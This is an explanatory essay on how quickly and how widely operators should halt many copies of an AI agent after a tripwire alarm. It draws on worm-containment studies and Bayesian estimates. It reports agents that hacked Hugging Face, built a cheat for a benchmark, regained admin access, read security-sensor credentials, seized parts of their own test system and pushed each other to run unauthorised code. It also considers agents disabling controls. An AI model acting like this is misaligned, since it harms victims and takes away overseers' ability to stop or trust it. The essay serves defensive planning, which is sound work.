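While an analyst checks an alarm, the other copies keep working. How much they do before someone stops them depends on how many there are, how fast they act, how long the response takes, and whether the stop reaches every copy that shares the fault.

### Where the time goes

Response time has four parts. The alert has to reach someone, and that person has to judge what it means. Someone with the authority then has to decide what to stop, and responders have to revoke the agents' credentials or shut the agents down.

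An alert arrives late if it goes to a log that nobody is watching. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. This isolation contains the agent, but it can also delay the alarm, because security software on the host computer can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

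Shutting down an AI system can take longer than expected. On 19 July, responders began stopping the test runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, according to OpenAI's event log. The log doesn't show how much of that time went on judging the alert and how much on deciding what to do. An administrator account that an agent had created that afternoon lasted until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the stop began. OpenAI didn't end all training and use of the research model until 25 July.

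Material that an agent leaves behind can also remain after the agent is stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this, so a complete stop includes finding and revoking any credentials the agents stole or made.

OpenAI's two new 30-minute limits, one for notifying staff and one for clearing a severe alert, cover the first three parts. If both steps took the full time, the agents would run for an hour before anyone started to shut them down, though paging should usually make the first step much shorter.

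### Copies, speed and delay

If each copy acts at a steady pace, the number of actions before the stop is

copies × actions per minute × minutes of delay

The table assumes that each copy takes one action a minute. It uses 700 copies, roughly the number of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

| Delay | Actions by one agent | Actions by 700 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | practically none | 23 |
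| 5 minutes | 5 | 3,500 |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 21,000 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 42,000 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | 334 | about 234,000 |

If a team takes half an hour to stop 700 agents, they can do as much in that time as one agent could in two weeks. Half an hour may have been fast enough for a single intruder who took 30 actions in that time. To hold 700 agents working at the same rate to 30 actions in total, the team would have to respond in less than three seconds.

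Actions are only a rough measure of harm, since most of those recovered from the Hugging Face attack failed. Investigators recovered 7,677 actions for the Saturday, or about five a minute from all the agents together. The agents also did a great deal that never reached Hugging Face, but a victim would probably see fewer than one action a minute from each agent.

For a single harmful act, such as reading an important password, the time until the first copy succeeds matters more than the total. Suppose one agent working alone would take eight hours on average, with the same chance of success in every minute. If 700 agents work independently, the first succeeds after 41 seconds on average. Real agents must complete a minimum number of steps, so the time can't shrink that far. Even so, the gap between a decoy alert and the first critical action, which Tracebit measured at eight minutes, may be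 much shorter when many agents search at once.

### When a discovery spreads

We have so far assumed that the number of harmful copies stays constant, but it can grow if one copy finds a way past an obstacle and passes it on. Suppose the number of copies using that method doubles every six minutes, starting from one. After half an hour, 32 copies are using it, and after an hour, 1,024. Stopping them after half an hour instead of an hour therefore cuts the number of copies involved by 97%, whereas with a constant number of copies it would only halve the number of actions.

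The growth ends once all the copies have joined, which takes about 57 minutes with 700 copies. After that, the harm again grows in proportion to time. Shortening the response time early on therefore matters far more than shortening it by the same amount later.

Greenblatt (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents developed their universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. Recovered actions from the attack itself rose nearly sevenfold from the Friday to the Saturday, which would mean doubling every nine hours if the growth had been steady. This is only a rough estimate, because daily totals can hide a much faster burst.

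### Containing Code Red

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and colleagues later simulated how fast defenders would have to react to contain a worm in *Internet Quarantine* (2003).

They used a standard model from epidemiology in which every vulnerable machine is either infected or still open to infection. If i is the infected share, it grows at the rate

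β × i × (1 − i)

where β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per second. The growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of new victims. Solving for the share at time t gives

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has infected half the machines. For a worm that tries r random addresses per second when N machines are vulnerable, β is r × N / 2^32, because there are 2^32 possible addresses.

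Moore and colleagues set r at 10 and N at 360,000. With these values, an infected machine finds a new victim every 20 minutes on average, and the number of infected machines at first doubles about every 14 minutes. The real Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, so the simulated worm spread more than twice as fast.

Luck also matters, because a worm that finds a few victims early gets a head start. In 100 simulated outbreaks with no defence, the worm had infected 55% of the machines after four hours on average, and 80% at the 95th percentile. Moore and colleagues therefore called a defence completely effective if, with 95% certainty, the worm infected no more than 1% of the machines within 24 hours.

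They compared two ways of stopping the worm: blocking each infected machine by its address, or identifying the worm's content once and filtering out all matching traffic.

Blocking infected machines is completely effective only if defenders react in less than 20 minutes. An infected machine reaches β × R others before it is blocked, where β is the infection rate and R is the reaction time. At 20 minutes, that is about one machine. If defenders react faster, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out. The outbreak keeps growing if they take longer, however many machines they block, and if they take two hours, the worm infects everything within the day.

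Filtering works if defenders react within two hours. The worm spreads freely until they do, but they can then block every later infection using only information from the first. The difference between the two methods remains for faster worms.

| Addresses tried per second | Time to block each infected machine | Time to filter all matching traffic | Share infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
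| 10 | 20 minutes | 2 hours | at most 1% |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes | at most 10% |
| 1,000 | not given | 2 minutes | described only as contained |

(The study elsewhere gives the same 18 minutes for holding the worm to 1%, which appears to be a slip.) For each machine to infect fewer than one other, blocking would have to take less than about 12 seconds at 1,000 addresses per second. These times include detecting the worm, whereas a tripwire's response time starts only when the alarm fires, so the limits on response time are even stricter.

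### Gaps in coverage

These results assume that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues then put the filters in only some networks, using a map of how the internet's networks connected in July 2001. With filters at the edge of 75% of customer networks and a two-hour reaction, the worm still infected more than 25% of the machines. Filters at only the 40 best-connected internet providers, which also carry other networks' traffic, kept infections below 5%.

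Faster worms spread even when filters covered more routes. Filters at the 100 best-connected providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. Even if these filters reacted in under a second, a worm trying 100 addresses per second would still infect at least 18% of the machines in a day, because infected machines kept using the few open routes. At that speed, defenders gain more by filtering the remaining routes than by reacting faster.

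A company that halts 99.7% of 10,000 AI agents leaves 30 running. OpenAI had a similarly incomplete shutdown in July, when it found a version of the research model still running six days after reporting that the whole family had been shut down.

### Slammer

In January 2003 a real worm, Slammer, spread almost as fast as the fastest simulated worm in the table above. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Infections from the simulated worm, which tries 1,000 addresses per second, would double every 8.3 seconds.

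Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It spread so fast because it fitted into a single small packet and didn't wait for replies, whereas the Code Red worm had to wait for each machine it contacted to answer. Within about three minutes, the infected machines were sending more than 55 million packets a second. Growth then slowed because parts of the network couldn't carry any more traffic.

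Defenders reacted quickly by human standards, and many sites were filtering the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before then. If the worm had stopped sending after ten minutes, defenders might never have found many of the infected machines. The researchers concluded that system administrators could not respond fast enough and that defences had to be automatic.

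Filtering also caused unusually little disruption in this case. The worm used a port, a numbered entry point for network traffic, that few important services needed, so the filters blocked almost nothing else. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, filtering could have done more harm than the worm.

### How far agents resemble worms

The difference between blocking and filtering applies well to AI agents. Revoking one agent's access is like blocking one machine, and must be repeated for every agent that picks up the same discovery. Halting everything that shares a task, a model or a channel is like filtering, because a single decision covers them all.

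Agents are much slower than worms, however, so people have a chance to respond. On 11 July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first release of Hugging Face's internal data and the first command an agent ran on the company's servers. Responders who understood the first event would have had plenty of time to prevent the second.

The company that runs the agents controls the computers they run on, so it can halt 700 agents without asking a hundred internet providers to cooperate. It also decides how many agents to run. When an intruder runs an openly available model on its own machines, the victim has no such control and can only block incoming traffic.

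In other ways, agents are harder to contain. A worm has to locate each machine it infects, but a message on a shared board reaches every agent that reads it. The number of agents using a discovery may jump without the slow early growth that gives defenders time to react. The speed depends on how often agents read the board and how many act on what they find. Some of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part, which an infected machine cannot do.

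Filtering also works only if the worm always looks the same. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm rewrote itself for every machine, filtering would work no better than blocking machines one by one. Agents given the same goal can easily find different routes to it, so a stop that depends on recognising one technique may miss many of the agents. Stopping them by account, task or model avoids this problem because it does not depend on what they try.

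### What one alarm says about the other copies

Whether to halt the other copies depends on how likely they are to share the fault. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a model and thinks there is a 1% chance of a model-wide fault, such as a bad habit from training. If the fault exists, each copy has a 5% chance of setting off a trap. If not, each has a 0.01% chance, through accidents and one-off errors.

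The chance of at least one alarm is then 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, with the fault and 1 − 0.9999^100, or 1.0%, without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a model-wide fault after at least one alarm is

0.01 × 0.994 / (0.01 × 0.994 + 0.99 × 0.00995) ≈ 50%

So at least one alarm raises the chance of a model-wide fault from 1% to about 50%, but that chance depends heavily on how many copies set off the trap. If all 100 copies have finished and exactly one set it off, the chance is only 3%, because a model-wide fault would have produced about five alarms. If exactly two did, the chance is 94%.

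A responder rarely has the final count, because the first alarm usually goes off while most copies are still working. The important number at that point is how many copies have already had a chance to touch the trap and didn't.

| Copies that passed the trap before the first alarm | Chance that the fault is model-wide |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 32 | 50% |
| 99 | 3% |

An alarm in the first few minutes is therefore more worrying than the same alarm at the end of a long, quiet run. If one copy in 100 sets off an early alarm, the other 99 may be silent only because they haven't reached the trap yet. A defender who counts them as having passed it may wrongly conclude that the problem is isolated.

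Letting the copies keep running would settle the question but risk more harm. A defender can safely get some of the same evidence by searching the records of finished runs. Anthropic began such a search of its own tests two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. It reported that the first three incidents it found involved three different models, and that the earliest dated from April. OpenAI's disclosure thus led to the discovery of related problems at Anthropic, where halting any one of the three models would have left the other two running.

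### Testing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on how often innocent copies trigger the decoy. If the rate is 1% instead of 0.01%, 100 copies will probably produce at least one false alarm, so an alarm raises the chance of a model-wide fault only from 1% to 1.6%. The first alarm from a new decoy is therefore weak evidence about the other copies until the defender knows how often honest work triggers it.

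A fault can also affect every copy but appear only rarely. A lone alarm is then less reassuring, because such a fault would often produce just one. If a faulty copy sets off the tripwire 1% of the time instead of 5%, exactly one alarm among 100 finished copies means a 27% chance of a model-wide fault instead of 3%.

**Different prompts** can hide a fault. Describing the sandbox and its rules cut escapes by up to 96% in tests by O'Rahilly and Kaviani. If such instructions cut the 5% rate by as much, to 0.2%, 100 faulty copies would have only an 18% chance of setting off any alarm. The absence of alarms from copies with careful instructions is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do without them.

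The fault may also lie in one task rather than the model. Suppose the 100 copies are split evenly across ten tasks, and there is a 5% chance that one task is badly designed and causes each copy working on it to set off the trap 20% of the time. The other assumptions stay as before. If exactly two copies set off the trap, the chance of a model-wide fault is 82% if they were working on different tasks, but about 0.5% if they were working on the same task, which is then almost certainly to blame. An alert should therefore show which task the copy was working on, since the responder may learn more from that than from the number of alarms.

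**Shared context** weakens the calculation further, because copies that read the same messages don't act independently. Two alarms may come from one copy that touched a decoy and a second that followed the first copy's directions. OpenAI found that during the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Both the model's own tendencies and the message mattered, and cutting off the board might have stopped that agent without halting anything else.

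### How much to halt

A defender can stop more or less of a group, and each choice leaves something running.

| What the defender halts | What keeps running | Cost if the halt was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | Every other copy, including any it has told about its discovery | One interrupted job |
| All instances on the same task | The same model on other tasks | A delayed test or project |
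| All instances of the model | Other models | Interruption for everyone who depends on the model |
| The channel the copies share | Every copy, working alone | Disruption to legitimate work that needs the channel |

**Halting one instance** requires giving it its own credentials. Cowork gives each virtual machine a limited session token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. OpenAI's agents shared one login for the package store, so revoking it would have affected every run that needed to install software. The honeytoken filter Anthropic describes also acts on single instances, before the model reads the request, but it doesn't stop instances that never encounter a token.

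**Halting a task group** was OpenAI's first step on 19 July. Responders stopped the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked new ones, because a halted test may otherwise restart on schedule. Halting a task group suits a fault in the task, but it misses copies that have carried the same behavior or stolen credentials into other work.

**Halting the whole model** stops those copies too, but is the most disruptive option. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it described the cost and delay to its research as significant. Only a small number of people inside OpenAI used the research model. Halting a public model would interrupt work for many customers, most of whom had nothing to do with the alarm.

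**Halting the channel** targets the spread directly and lets honest copies keep working. It disrupts the least work when legitimate tasks hardly use the channel, as with the port that Slammer used. OpenAI's package store was a harder case, because agents needed it for their assigned work. Responders first blocked the research environment's access to the store and later removed the store from that environment. Cutting a channel doesn't undo what copies have already learned, and they may find another channel, as OpenAI's agents did within days of the first rebuild.

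Another option is to slow the copies down, which reduces the speed in the formula for harm. If every copy runs at a tenth of its pace, responders have ten times as long before the copies take the same number of actions. Moore and colleagues discuss a similar proposal for worms, which limits how often each machine may contact new ones. If every machine had this limit, it could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without much effect on ordinary traffic, but the worm would still spread exponentially.

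*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. It would also create a duty to report incidents, but with an exemption for red-teaming and other structured testing. That exemption might well have covered the OpenAI incident, which the bill's sponsors cite as an example.

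### Choosing between a needless halt and a late one

The earlier probabilities help with the choice. Halting every copy is worthwhile if

chance of a model-wide fault × damage from letting it run > chance of no such fault × cost of a needless halt

If an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, halting is worthwhile when the damage it would prevent is greater than the loss from a needless halt. At 3%, the damage has to be about 31 times the loss. At 94%, halting is worthwhile even if the loss would be almost 17 times the damage.

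A short pause is much less disruptive than a long one. If responders can freeze the copies for ten minutes and then let them continue where they left off, even a small chance of serious damage justifies the pause. During the pause, responders can check how many copies had passed the trap, what their tasks were and whether the copies had been in contact.

This is a reason to start with a wide stop and narrow it as evidence comes in. OpenAI did the opposite in July, widening its stop from the runs of one test to the message board and then to a whole family of models. That order is natural when people are still finding out what happened, but it lets copies outside the first stop run for longer. Starting wide makes sense only if a pause is easy to reverse. A paused test loses a few minutes, but an agent stopped halfway through changing a customer's database may leave it in a worse state than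 if it had finished.

### Automatic stops and human judgement

Only a program can respond in two seconds, so some kinds of harm require an automatic stop. But an automatic stop also acts on false alarms, and the amount of work lost depends on how many copies it halts. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies produce 100 false alarms in a full day of work. If each alarm halts only the copy that triggered it, for ten minutes, an average copy loses ten minutes every 100 days. If each alarm halts all 10,000 copies for ten minutes, they are idle about 41% of the time. With one false alarm a day instead of 100, they would be idle 0.7% of the time.

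A wide automatic stop therefore needs a far more reliable trigger than a narrow one. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocks roughly 0.4% of harmless commands, which is acceptable when the agent can try something else. But the 10,000 copies in the example take ten million actions a day. If auto mode checked all of them, it would wrongly block about 40,000, and no company could halt every copy that often.

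Auto mode also misses about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. If 700 copies each attempted one, around 119 would get through, and a single success might be enough if that copy could tell the others. Blocking individual actions reduces the harm from each copy, but stopping a group that shares discoveries also requires a control that acts on the whole group.

People know things that a program may not, such as whether a port sweep was part of an assigned test. But users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests, which suggests that people are less dependable as a constant check. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic doubts this will work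 well with many agents at once, because a person has to notice the problem first.

Public guidance combines human and automatic control but doesn't fully settle when to use each. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, recommended human approval for high-impact actions, live monitoring, and a way to interrupt or halt agents where necessary, but did not say whether a person or a program should trigger the halt. OpenAI goes further, planning responses that vary with severity and, eventually, fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. In the meantime, it is building a system that ends a test if the staff it pages don't answer.

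These positions are compatible if a program can stop agents on its own but needs human approval to let them continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works partly this way, because an unresolved alert leads to a pause. This arrangement suits internal tests, where a needless pause does little harm. It is less suitable for a hospital or a power company, where stopping an agent could itself be a high-impact action that needs approval.

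If one contact with a decoy automatically halts every copy, anyone who can steer a single copy to the decoy can shut down the whole service. Requiring two alarms from unrelated tasks would make this harder, and the earlier calculation suggests that two such alarms are also much better evidence of a model-wide fault. But waiting for the second alarm would delay the full stop, and until then the operator would have to rely on an automatic block on the first copy.

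The stop also has to work from somewhere the agents can't reach, without depending on any machine or login they use. By the time OpenAI's responders acted on 19 July, agents had read credentials for the company's security sensors and had taken control of parts of the system that ran their own test. Responders could still end the runs, but a group of agents with the same access and a reason to keep running might have tried to disable the controls first.

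Human judgement matters most when deciding whether to restart, because a program that detects contact with a decoy can't check whether anyone has fixed the cause. OpenAI is drawing up clearer rules on who may approve a restart, and after the July incident it didn't let even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests resume automatically. Earlier that month, it had restarted them three days after the outage, when the people in charge still didn't know about the message board.
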